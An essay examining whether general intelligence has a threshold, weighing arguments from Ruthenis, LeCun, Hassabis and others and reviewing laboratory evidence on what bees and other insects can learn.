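In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that AI capabilities will jump sharply when AGI arrives, because he believes general intelligence is binary. He thinks a general mind must be able to build a mental model of anything, including things unlike any it has met, and to plan with whatever concepts it has just built. A mind with only the first ability could form a new concept but would not know how to use it until it had practised.

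Suppose a woman forgets everything she knew about noughts and crosses. She then learns the rules and has an hour to think before she plays against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win easily. She might play practice games in her head, but she can tell from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable, because more winning lines pass through it than through any other. He thinks an animal, by contrast, learns what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time. For example, when it finds a new fruit, it eats some and either likes the taste or doesn't.

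He also argues that if the human mind were only a bundle of special skills, other animals should have skills that people couldn't make sense of. But biologists can usually work out why an octopus's behavior is useful, and he knows of nothing in the universe that people have proved unable to model.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because people may fail to notice what they can't understand. Much of nature also baffled people for most of history. They made sense of it by using language to pool observations over many generations, which could produce a sudden change in what humans knew without a sudden change in their minds.

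The noughts and crosses example has a similar problem. A crow's failure to learn a game from a description might show only that it lacks language. Critics add that programmers combined planning with very general models of the world long ago. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings. Practical approximations to AIXI have improved AI much less than other advances, so the critics conclude that most of the benefit comes from accumulating good concepts and methods.

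Ruthenis replies that the general method is useful only in a mind that already has a rich model of the world, and that this is why researchers didn't find it in the last century. This is plausible, but one would also expect it if small minds ran the same method and gained little from it. He grants that animals could be doing this, because a weak general intelligence would be very hard to distinguish from a good collection of learned habits.

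He also accepts that an AGI could be weak, at or below human level. He worries that developers wouldn't recognise it and would keep training it until it was dangerous. So the main modern defender of a sharp threshold doesn't put it at the level of a typical person.

### Where the threshold could lie

General intelligence may have no threshold, in which case minds differ only in how many kinds of thing they can learn and how well. There may be a threshold below human level, so that a mind could be general but weaker than a person's. Or the threshold may be at human level, so that anything weaker than a person has only a collection of separate skills. Only a threshold at human level would make step 2 false, but a lower one could still exclude bees and so defeat step 3.

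If there is no threshold, a big enough bundle of separate abilities might count as general. Dhar and colleagues offer a definition that allows this. They equate a model's generality with its expected performance over a possibly infinite environment of tasks, and they point out that a model can do well by this definition without any single ability behind all its successes. Defenders of a threshold would answer that a bundle won't cope with tasks its designer never thought of, but the ability to cope with new tasks could also come in degrees.

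Children learn many kinds of thing but do most of them worse than adults, which is good evidence against a threshold at human level, if that means the level of a typical adult. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) count children, average adults and Einstein as all having general intelligence, at varying levels. A child's general intelligence does not depend on her growing up, because a child learning a card game would still be learning it if she were never going to get any cleverer.

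A better reason for putting the threshold high is that humans are the only species known to have developed science. If brains improved gradually, the first species to cross the threshold would probably be only slightly above it, so the range of general minds weaker than people would be narrow. An AI improving quickly might pass through that range in months, and the difference between AGI and human-level AI would then hardly affect forecasts. An engineer could still build a general system weaker than people, however, by giving it little memory or a slow processor.

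### What evidence would help

One test for a threshold is to plot how many kinds of task various animals or AI systems can learn and look for a jump. A smooth curve would not rule out a threshold, because breadth can grow gradually even if it depends on a binary property. For example, a child who can sound out any written word can start reading about any subject, but she needs years to learn much about most of them. Gradual improvement may also continue for a long time before it produces the binary property.

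A more direct test would look for the ability Ruthenis describes in systems that are weak at everything else. Researchers could invent many simple games, explain the rules, and see whether a program chose sensible first moves without any practice. If a program that loses to most ten-year-olds could do this reliably across very different games, that would be good evidence that any threshold lies below adult human level. If programs managed it only once they matched adults at most other things, the threshold would look much closer to human level. A steady rise from occasional to frequent success would suggest there is no threshold. The games would have to be new in structure as well as in name, or the program might be reusing what it had learned from old ones.

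Ruthenis considers a harder test for AI, which is to train a system on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it can make later discoveries. If the gap between the cutoff date and the discoveries is short, the system might succeed by combining two known ideas from distant fields that no single scientist had mastered. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, success would be convincing, but most people would fail the same test. He thinks there may be a suitable gap in between but doesn't know how to find it. Another proposal is to remove one field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and see whether the system reinvents it when given the problems that first led to that field.

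Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for general intelligence the way they test software. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks people show their generality by choosing their own motives and problems. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced by a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that he would, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. But almost every human would fail such a test, and it can't detect a weak general intelligence.

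### Whether humans are general

Some researchers argue that people aren't general either. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy calls an agent fully general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a standard humans don't meet. Computer programs have recovered passwords from the sound of typing and estimated what a person looks like from a recording of her voice, and Yampolskiy doubts that an unaided human could learn to do either efficiently. He also quotes Chollet's example that people are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

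In LeCun's favourite example, a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each of a newborn baby's eyes to the brain, then reconnects them in a random order that never changes. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain is organised to receive signals from neighbouring points close together. A plain neural network, in which every input connects to every unit of the first layer, would learn equally well from the scrambled signal. But because it has no built-in assumptions about neighbouring points, it usually needs more examples than a specialised network to learn from ordinary pictures.

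In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people.

Most of these examples show limits on capability more than limits on generality. Carlsen loses to computers, but he did learn chess, and so can almost anyone. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though much less precisely than a bat. Even the person with LeCun's scrambled eye learns to see, though less well. A person who can learn a great many things, but is poor at some of them by the standards of a machine or a bat, fits the description of a general intelligence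 with limited capability.

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a system built like a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that humans invented chess than that machines now beat them at it.

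Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people, whose time, memory and attention are limited, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, since the row of lamps in Rule 110 could also run any learning program if given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis's remark about chess is the better argument, because people invented the game and learned to play it with ordinary brains in ordinary lifetimes.

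### The no-free-lunch theorems

LeCun supports his view with the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s. Suppose a forager knows which of nine kinds of mushroom are poisonous and must guess whether a tenth kind is. The tenth is poisonous in half of all the conceivable worlds that match what the forager knows about the first nine. If these worlds are equally likely, the forager's experience doesn't help, and no way of guessing will be right more than half the time.

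David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it for yes-or-no problems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*: averaged over all such problems, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right. Another version, which involves no averaging, says that for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly but that a different learner does perfectly. LeCun tells Manyika that any learning system can therefore learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and that a completely general intelligence can never exist.

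By the same reasoning, nothing could meet Yampolskiy's standard of learning whatever any other agent can learn, at least from the same amount of data. He suggests that an AI could avoid the theorems' limits by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But a rule for choosing is itself an algorithm, so the theorems apply to it too.

The no-free-lunch theorems are a much weaker objection to ordinary generality, because they give equal weight to every conceivable problem, and almost all conceivable problems are pure noise. Noise has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that it has no description much shorter than itself. At most one string of bits in 1,024 has a description 11 or more bits shorter than the string. Real data is far more compressible, and an ordinary text file often shrinks to less than half its size.

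Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share this simple structure, so one learner that favours simple answers can do well at many of them. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data, including records of flight delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The tables had none of the spatial patterns of a photograph, but the networks still favoured the correct answers over random ones. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random settings did this to some degree.

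*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts much of this but asks what the simplicity is relative to. The past success of simple models is a reason to trust them only if the future will be like the past, which is the assumption in question. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem about all learning from experience in the eighteenth century. It is no more a problem for general minds than for specialised ones, since a bee that returns to yesterday's flowers relies on the same assumption.

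The theorems do show that a claim of generality has to specify a range of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* shows how easily a change in the range can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 96 per cent of tasks to count as broad, and it always fails one task. If that task makes up 5 per cent of the test, the system fails, even if it passed before. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a similar point about learners that meet their material level by level. Arranging the same infinite material into different levels can push the level a learner needs beyond any limit, so a guarantee for one arrangement may not hold for another, such as ordering theorems by difficulty.

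### Generality without universality

The best reply to the critics is that "general" has never meant "universal". A general practitioner treats most of the complaints that people bring to her, and she is still called general though she doesn't do brain surgery. Similarly, a general intelligence can be one that can learn many different learnable domains in a reasonable time and from a reasonable amount of experience. Chen and colleagues argue along similar lines in their *Nature* comment. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports their example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People can't do that, but they are still generally intelligent.

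Goldfeder and colleagues try to rule out this reply with a dilemma. If a definition of AGI covers every computable task, no system can satisfy it, and if it covers fewer tasks, it isn't about generality. They insist that the distinction matters because researchers who mistake human abilities for general ones may settle for imitating people. That is a good reason not to treat humans as the model of generality. But they also say that people can do or quickly learn an incredible range of things, which is all that the ordinary sense of "general" requires.

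Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so a specialist should outperform it. This would be decisive if every task needed separate effort, but a child who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for history and for chemistry. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and do harm when they compete. A specialist therefore has an advantage at its own task, but a weaker all-rounder can still be general.

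If humans are only one point on a scale of generality, human level is not a natural place for general intelligence to begin. Anyone who defines AGI by it needs another reason, such as an interest in when machines will be able to take over human jobs. LeCun tells Manyika that by "advanced machine intelligence" he means the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, which need not be at human level.

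However, the existence of a scale doesn't mean that insects are on it. If an adult human counts as general despite all the things she can't learn, it would be arbitrary not to call a mind general because it could learn slightly less than she can. But if we repeated that step often enough, we would have to call a thermostat general.

Generality also isn't really a single scale. *Human ≠ AGI* describes dolphins, elephants, mice and people as general in different but overlapping sets of domains. A mind that can learn everything another can, and more, is clearly more general, but a human and a dolphin may each be able to learn things the other can't. Yampolskiy nevertheless reserves the term AGI for an agent that can learn everything learnable, and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. By his definition, an AGI could not be merely human-level or weaker.

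## What insects can learn, and how

Instincts alone would not make an insect generally intelligent, so the case that insects are depends on experiments in which they face problems no wild insect meets, such as pulling strings, opening plastic boxes and telling two dots from three. Most of these experiments use honeybees or bumblebees, because a forager that finds sugar in a laboratory keeps flying back for more.

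Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) compares a bumblebee's brain to a sesame seed. Kovac (2026), in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, reports that it has around one million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Nearly every feat that bees perform in the laboratory has a possible mechanism much simpler than the ability it seems to reveal.

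### Same and different

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues taught honeybees to choose a colour by whether it matched one they had just seen. Each bee entered a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a blue disc, and reached a fork with one arm marked blue and the other yellow. Some bees found sugar only in the arm that matched the sample, and others only in the arm that didn't. The sample alternated between the two colours, so a bee could not reliably find the sugar by always flying to blue. The experimenters then tested the bees on patterns they had never seen, without rewarding any choice.

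*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that bees trained to match patterns were right about 75 per cent of the time, with both familiar and new patterns. Bees that had learned to match smells could also match things they saw. Learning to match took 60 trials, whereas a bee needs only about three to learn that a smell means food.

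Sameness is a relation between things and not a feature of any one of them, so many psychologists had assumed that learning it takes something like a mammal's cortex. Cope and colleagues modelled the mushroom bodies, the parts of a bee's brain that link sights and smells with rewards. Their network learned the task about as well as the bees did, though nothing in it represents sameness. In the simplest version it works like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

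1. The simulated bee passes a blue sample. The cells for blue respond with 100 units of activity, and for a few minutes afterwards they respond to blue with only 50. Real bees' brains show a similar drop, of up to half.
2. At the fork the bee meets one arm at a time and either goes in or turns away. Yellow is fresh, so it produces 100 units, and blue produces 50.
3. A relay neuron adds up all this activity and fires only if the total is above 75. It fires for yellow and stays silent for blue.
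4. The relay neuron inhibits the "go" response. If the bee enters the yellow arm and finds no sugar, the inhibition gets stronger, and the bee becomes less likely to enter an arm with a fresh colour. If it does find sugar there, the inhibition gets weaker and the bee goes in more readily.
5. The experimenter replaces the colours with stripes. The relay neuron responds to the amount of activity, whichever cells produce it, so a fresh pattern of stripes has the same effect as yellow had.

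The simulated bee has learned to avoid or approach whatever it hasn't just seen. The fuller version of the model also starts with a slight preference for the arm that doesn't match, and Giurfa's bees showed signs of the same preference. Biologists have recorded the fading response in bees, but nobody has shown that a bee uses it to solve this task, so the relay's role is still a proposal.

Researchers who believe that bees have concepts don't see the network as evidence against their view. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, a 2021 review, describes it as a step towards finding the circuit behind concept learning, and argues that very small neural architectures can extract the regularities behind a concept. That is a fair reply if having a concept just means being able to sort new things by a relation.

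The network's version of sameness is limited, though. A child who has just looked through a cupboard can still pick out two matching cups. If an experimenter showed the network both colours shortly before the fork, it would respond weakly to both and have no basis for choosing between them. If a bee passed this test, the network would not explain how.

Bees can also simplify a task by the way they fly. In one experiment, honeybees could tell whether a figure was above or below a reference figure, so they seemed to have learned the concepts "above" and "below". Guiraud, Roper and Chittka filmed them and proposed that a bee needs to inspect only the bottom of each pattern, because if the reference figure is there, the other one must be above it (*High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, 2018).

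*Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* (2025) reports that wild bees transferred a spatial relation from one layout to another, which great apes had failed to do in earlier studies. Because the wild bees' previous experience is unknown, repeating the experiment in a laboratory would be more informative than the comparison with apes.

### Small numbers and zero

Scarlett Howard and colleagues (2018) trained honeybees with white cards that showed one to four black shapes. Some bees got sugar for landing at the card with more shapes, and others for landing at the one with fewer. When the experimenters offered a blank card, bees that had learned "fewer" tended to prefer it, and they chose it more often the more shapes the other card had. Howard's group concluded that bees place zero at the bottom of the number scale.

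Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, produced nearly the same choices as bees with four simulated neurons. The task needs so few neurons mainly because of how a bee flies. It inspects a card from one or two centimetres away, so it sees only a small patch at a time and passes over the shapes one by one. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees went back to fewer than 1 per cent of the items.

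In the model, a brightness neuron fires whenever the view changes from light to dark or back, and it feeds two memory neurons. A single change nearly fills the quick memory because the signal to it is strong, while the slow memory gets a weak signal and fills a little with each change. An evaluation neuron subtracts the slow memory from the quick one, so its output falls as more shapes go by. A bee looking for "fewer" lands if the output is still high when it finishes the card. A blank card adds least to the slow memory, so it gets the highest rating. No part of the circuit stands for zero, and the circuit never compares two cards.

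The circuit slightly outperforms real bees, since it chooses zero over two and Howard's bees failed to. Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020), in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, also point out that Vasas and Chittka tuned it by hand, which leaves open how a bee would get the right connections. But the model can be tested, because it predicts that a bee that has to pause partway through a card will undercount, and that no bee can learn to choose the middle one of three numbers.

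A more damaging possibility is that the bees paid no attention to number at all. Three shapes usually have more edge than two, a larger convex hull (the area inside a rubber band stretched around them) and a higher spatial frequency (dark and light alternate more often across the card). MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained 20 honeybees on Howard's own cards, half of them on "more" and half on "fewer", until each bee got at least eight out of ten choices right, which took about 41 choices on average.

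The bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time with shapes they hadn't seen in training. They then saw cards that all had two shapes, but some cards had more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency than others. Bees that counted should have had no preference, but about two thirds of the choices followed the other cues. When these cues conflicted with number, so that two shapes had more edge than three, 63 per cent of choices followed the cues. Three teams in Finland and China ran the tests, and the results did not differ by country.

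MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine neurons that responds only to spatial frequency. It applied a "more" or "fewer" rule to new shapes, to numbers outside its training range and to the blank card. A blank card has no alternation of dark and light, so it has the lowest spatial frequency, and the network can rank it below the other cards without a concept of zero.

According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, Howard's group had defended its methods against earlier critics by saying that its bees saw thousands of different patterns and that it had controlled for surface area, density, arrangement and convex hull. Those controls cover several of the cues but not spatial frequency, and MaBouDi's group found that the convex hull still tended to grow with number in the 2018 cards.

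*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022) gives a better reply with a different design. Bees trained on one number, then saw two identical cards showing another number, one on the left and one on the right. The side they preferred depended on the number they had trained with. Because the cards were identical, differences in edge or hull could not explain the choice. Bees might still be arranging amounts of something, rather than numbers, from left to right. The paper itself argues that bees judge number and size with a common system for magnitude.

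The dispute is important for deciding whether bees count, but less so for deciding whether they learn flexibly. Even if a bee learned only to choose the busier card, it still generalized when it applied that rule to unfamiliar shapes.

### From one sense to another

Rules that carry over between senses are harder to explain by simple cues such as edge length or spatial frequency, because touch and sight don't share those cues. Cwyn Solvi and colleagues (2020) gave bumblebees cubes and spheres, with sugar in one shape and a bitter liquid in the other. Some bees learned in the dark, by touch alone. When they later saw the shapes in the light, under clear covers that kept them from touching, they spent more time at the shape that had held sugar. Bees that had learned by sight could also pick out the right shape by touch.

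Bees might do this by storing a picture of the object that both sight and touch can use. A simpler explanation would be a built-in link between how a corner feels and how it looks. The experiment used only a cube and a sphere, which can be told apart by a single feature. Irregular objects that differ only in how their parts fit together would be a stronger test.

Zeng, Barron and colleagues (2026) reported in *Flexible, abstract rhythm perception in bumblebees* that free-flying bumblebees learned to tell apart two repeating patterns of flashes, and still recognised them when the flashes came faster or slower. Other bees learned rhythms from a vibrating floor at the junction of a maze. One of the researchers gave *New Scientist* an example, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumble bees have a surprising sense of rhythm despite their tiny brains*, in which dot, dash, dot, dash meant that the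 sugar was to the right. These bees then responded correctly to the same rhythms in flashing light.

Within weeks, Ning, ten Cate and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythm abstraction in bumble bees remains inconclusive*, called the claim premature. The bees may have recognised only part of the pattern, such as one long flash. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* (2025) had shown that bumblebees can learn to tell short flashes from long ones. Sceptics want tests that stretch the gaps in the same proportion as the flashes, because bees could recognise a gap whose length hasn't changed. Even if the sceptics are right, the bees did apply to light what they had learned from vibration.

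### Strings and boxes

Experiments in which bees have to handle objects come closer to what people ordinarily mean by solving a problem. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* by Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), bumblebees could see a blue artificial flower full of sugar water under a small transparent table, but could reach it only by pulling a string that stuck out from the edge. All the bees already knew that blue flowers held sugar.

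| Bees | Situation | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 291 untrained | First five minutes with the string | 0 |
| 25 untrained | Another five minutes | 2 |
| 40 trainees | Training with the flower further under the table at each step | 23 |
| 25 observers | After watching a trained bee pull ten times | 15 |
| 15 observers | After watching the flower move with no bee pulling | 0 |
| 27 observers | After watching a trained bee, but with the string coiled | 0 |
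| 8 experienced pullers | With the string coiled | 3 |

Training took about five hours per bee. The two bees that succeeded without help had tried many different approaches and moved the string by accident while reaching under the table.

The coiled-string test shows how the observers solved the straight-string task. With a straight string, every tug brings the blue flower nearer, and because the bee already connects blue with sugar, each tug is a small reward. With a coiled string, the early tugs only take up the slack. Every observer failed the coiled-string test, although macaques and wolves have solved similar puzzles. Alem and colleagues conclude that watching taught the observers where to go and something about the string, and that they worked out the pulling by trial and error. When the string stuck out from a different side of the table, none of the observers got the sugar.

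Those modest abilities were enough for string pulling to spread from bee to bee. The experimenters put one trained bee into each of three colonies and let the foragers work in pairs. After 150 paired visits per colony, 54 of 104 foragers could pull strings, compared with none in three colonies that had no trained bee. The technique kept spreading in one colony after its trained bee died partway through the experiment.

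Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained bumblebees to roll a ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar. The bees watched a demonstrator move the farthest of three balls, but on their own turn they tended to use the nearest, even if it was a different colour. This suggests that they had not copied the demonstrator exactly but had picked up the goal, or at least the useful part of the method. A simpler explanation is that watching drew them towards balls and the centre, and they used the nearest ball because they reached it first.

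*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) then tested bees on a box that opened with a single push. Some bees learned to open it alone, but they were less proficient than bees with a demonstrator. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) added a step. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push the red tab that uncovered the sugar.

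Three bee colonies had access to closed boxes for a total of 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the demonstrators didn't learn to push the blue tab until the experimenters put sugar under it, which they later removed gradually. Yet 5 of 15 inexperienced bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator for at most about 13 hours, without ever getting a reward for the blue tab. According to Bridges and colleagues, nobody had shown before that a non-human animal can learn from others what it can't discover for itself.

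The demonstrators' technique suggests a simple explanation for how some observers learned. Some demonstrators made two separate pushes with a detour in between, and all five of their observers failed. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, and five of their ten observers succeeded. An observer that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator made nearly the same movements and reached the sugar almost at once, so for that bee the task was close to a single step. With only 15 observers, the comparison is suggestive at best, and the difference in how long learners and non-learners spent following was not statistically significant.

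### The ball under the flower

The most striking result so far, published in *Science* in June 2026, comes from a version of Wolfgang Köhler's century-old experiment in which a chimpanzee stacked boxes to reach a banana. Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues (2026), in *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, describe how bumblebees learned that a blue ring on the floor meant sugar. In the test, the ring was on a chamber ceiling too high for a standing bee to reach but too low to let it fly, and a loose Styrofoam ball lay nearby. Each bee had one trial of up to 15 minutes.

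Sixteen of 22 bees moved the ball under the ring and climbed onto it. The lead researcher, Akshaye Bhambore, told Kovac that a few others ignored the ball and hung from the ceiling to drink. These bees were counted as failures, although their solution was arguably better.

Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, and Olli Loukola, who led the group, told Michigan Public that the bees in this test might have been playing and solved it by chance. So the researchers put up a barrier that hid the ring from where the ball started. About 80 per cent of a new batch of bees still succeeded. A harder version had several barriers and included a control group with no ring, to check whether bees would roll balls to that spot anyway. In the last experiment, a bee saw which of two compartments held the ring and later had to bring the ball into that one when both were hidden. Bhambore and colleagues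 conclude that the bees were pursuing a goal and not just responding to what they saw.

The word "spontaneous" needs qualifying. The University of Oulu, in *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, states that nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball, and that they knew only that the flower held sugar and that the ball could move. But the data description lists displacing a ball to get at sugar among the kinds of experience that different groups received. That experience involved pushing a ball off a flower, so pushing one under a flower was still a new solution, but the bees may already have learned to connect moving balls with getting sugar.

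The barriers also didn't remove all feedback, because a bee could look behind the barrier and come back. The researchers recorded how often bees did this and whether they corrected the ball's course. A bee that remembers where the ring is and heads there while still holding the ball would bring the ball along without planning to stand on it. This wouldn't explain why bees came back for a ball they had left behind, if many did, and the recordings of their movements should help to settle whether they did. Loukola says he isn't claiming that bees think like humans.

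Bumblebees failed to pull a string in all 291 first attempts, but the same species solved the ball problem most of the time. Both problems require an indirect route to a visible or remembered flower. The most likely reason for the difference is that bumblebees take readily to rolling balls and remember places well, but have no habit that would lead them to tug at a string.

### When insects get stuck

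The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described the most famous case of insect rigidity in 1879. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone to inspect. While one wasp was underground, Fabre moved her cricket a short distance. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre repeated this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

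The story became a favourite in the study of the mind. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took it up in his work on free will. In *The Sphex Story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) went back to the original observations and found that the results had been mixed from the start, though writers who retold the story left out the wasps that stopped repeating their behaviour. When Fabre tried another colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three removals. Later experiments, the last from 1985, didn't find endless repetition to be the rule either.

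Keijzer also doubts that repetition is a good example of rigidity. If something has just moved a wasp's prey, checking the burrow again isn't obviously foolish, since whatever moved the prey could have disturbed the burrow too. Forty checks are harder to defend, but an account of what insects can do should include both the wasp that checks forty times and the wasp that stops after three.

In Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) found males of one jewel beetle species trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, and reflected light much as a female's wing covers do. The entomologists laid four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males stayed until they were removed, one of them even while ants were biting him. A wine bottle of a different brown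 did not attract them.

The male beetles evidently respond to a few cues that reliably distinguished females until people started throwing bottles out of cars. Their behavior is rigid less because they mistook bottles for females than because they failed to correct the mistake, since nothing a bottle did or failed to do sent them away. This evidence concerns courtship in one species and doesn't show how well the same beetle would learn about food.

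Insects can also build elaborate structures through fixed behaviour. Amii's *What wasps can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that each worker wasp follows the same simple building instructions and responds to what the others have already built, so the nest takes shape although no wasp has a plan of it. A honeycomb or termite mound therefore does not by itself prove that the insects that built it are intelligent.

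Even the bees in the learning experiments got stuck in ways that look absurd to people. In the string experiment, untrained bees kept trying to reach the flower through the top of the transparent table. In the two-step box, they pushed the blocked red tab repeatedly and then gave up, and trained demonstrators often tried it first although they knew the full sequence. Individual bees also differ, as the title of *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* (2026) indicates.

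Insects can learn on top of their inborn responses. Bumblebees have reflexes for avoiding obstacles, but they can also learn to avoid them using the colour of a lamp, a cue that doesn't signal obstacles in the wild. Jeschke, Stahlsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues to prevent negative consequences*, trained bumblebees in a tunnel with a transparent barrier, where a panel of lights changed colour as soon as a bee first hit the barrier. Once the barrier was gone, the bees avoided the side that had been blocked in 81 per cent of their choices in response to the colour shown before the collision.

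### How far the flexibility goes

Bees can learn to associate a reward or a danger with signals that mean nothing in nature, and can apply what they have learned to colours, shapes and patterns that weren't part of the training. The small network models don't disprove this, since even a circuit that only detects novelty can handle stripes that are new to it. But the models do cast doubt on what the ability should be called and how much further it would generalise.

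Experimenters generally gave each new problem to different bees, so there is much less evidence about what any single bee can learn than the list of feats suggests. Bridges and colleagues cite an average foraging life of about eight days for a bumblebee, and training a demonstrator for the two-step box took two days. Experimenters also tend to select the keenest foragers. The experiments with strings, boxes, numbers and rhythms therefore show what bees as a group can learn, but nobody knows how many of these things one bee could learn in its life.

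A million neurons leave plenty of room for special-purpose circuits. *Counting insects* estimates that a module of about 500 neurons for small numbers would hardly show up in the anatomy of even a fruit fly's brain. Bees might therefore have evolved a separate circuit for each kind of problem that flowers present, but they can't have evolved one for Styrofoam balls or sliding plastic tabs. To solve those problems, a bee has to combine abilities it uses for other things, such as linking cues with food, remembering places, following other bees and repeating movements that have just worked.

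These abilities serve a bee well when each step brings some sign of sugar. They mostly fail when a necessary step brings no immediate reward, as with the coiled string and the blue tab. The main exception is the ball under the hidden flower, because moving the ball brings no sugar until the bee climbs on top of it. If other laboratories get the same result with bees that have never moved a ball for a reward, it will be hard to explain by association alone.

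## Whether insects and other animals count as generally intelligent

Step 3 of the argument requires insects and other animals to actually be generally intelligent, and learning to pull strings and slide plastic tabs is not enough to show that they are. Four criteria bear on the question: what range of tasks an animal handles, whether it learns tasks that evolution did not prepare it for, whether it transfers what it has learned from one domain to another, and whether a common ability underlies its different skills.

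### The range of tasks

An animal meets this criterion if it copes with many different kinds of situation, whether by instinct or by learning. A worker honeybee feeds larvae, builds comb, guards the nest, finds her way home over several kilometres and shows other bees where food is. Mice, crows and chimpanzees can do at least as many different things.

The usual explanation for this breadth is evolutionary, and it is persuasive. A Go program deals with 361 points and fixed rules, whereas an animal must constantly predict what it will see and feel next from noisy signals, and correct its mistakes. Its environment also changes as the climate shifts, prey evolve new defences and competitors arrive. After hundreds of millions of years of this, any lineage that could do only one thing should have died out, so the animals alive today should descend from generalists. Defenders of this view compare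 the gap between people and other animals to the gap between an adult with a doctorate and a child, who is less clever but just as general.

Bird species that invent new behaviour more often tend to have larger brains and to colonise new places more successfully, according to *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of the evidence on animals by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017). This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that flexible behaviour protects animals against unfamiliar conditions.

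The same review shows why surviving in a complex world does not require general intelligence. When a problem recurs in the same form every generation, natural selection tends to favour an inherited solution, which works quickly and needs no practice. Learning takes time and brain tissue, and some individuals never learn what they need, so it is an advantage mainly when the problem is unpredictable.

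Whether an animal needs to learn depends more on how fast its environment changes than on how much. Genes can adjust to a change spread over ten thousand generations, but not to a patch of clover that runs dry by noon, so a bee has to learn which flowers are worth visiting. Bees learn about flowers better than about anything else. A varied world explains why animals have many solutions, but those solutions could still be separate from one another.

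Learning ability does not always benefit an animal, even where it should. *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees is negatively correlated with lifetime resource collection* (Evans, Smith and Raine, 2017) tested how well 85 bumblebees learned a visual task, then followed their foraging in the field. Fast and slow learners collected food at comparable rates. Results in other animals are mixed. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports the link named in its title, while *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) found that in one wild bird species the better performers raised fewer young to fledging.

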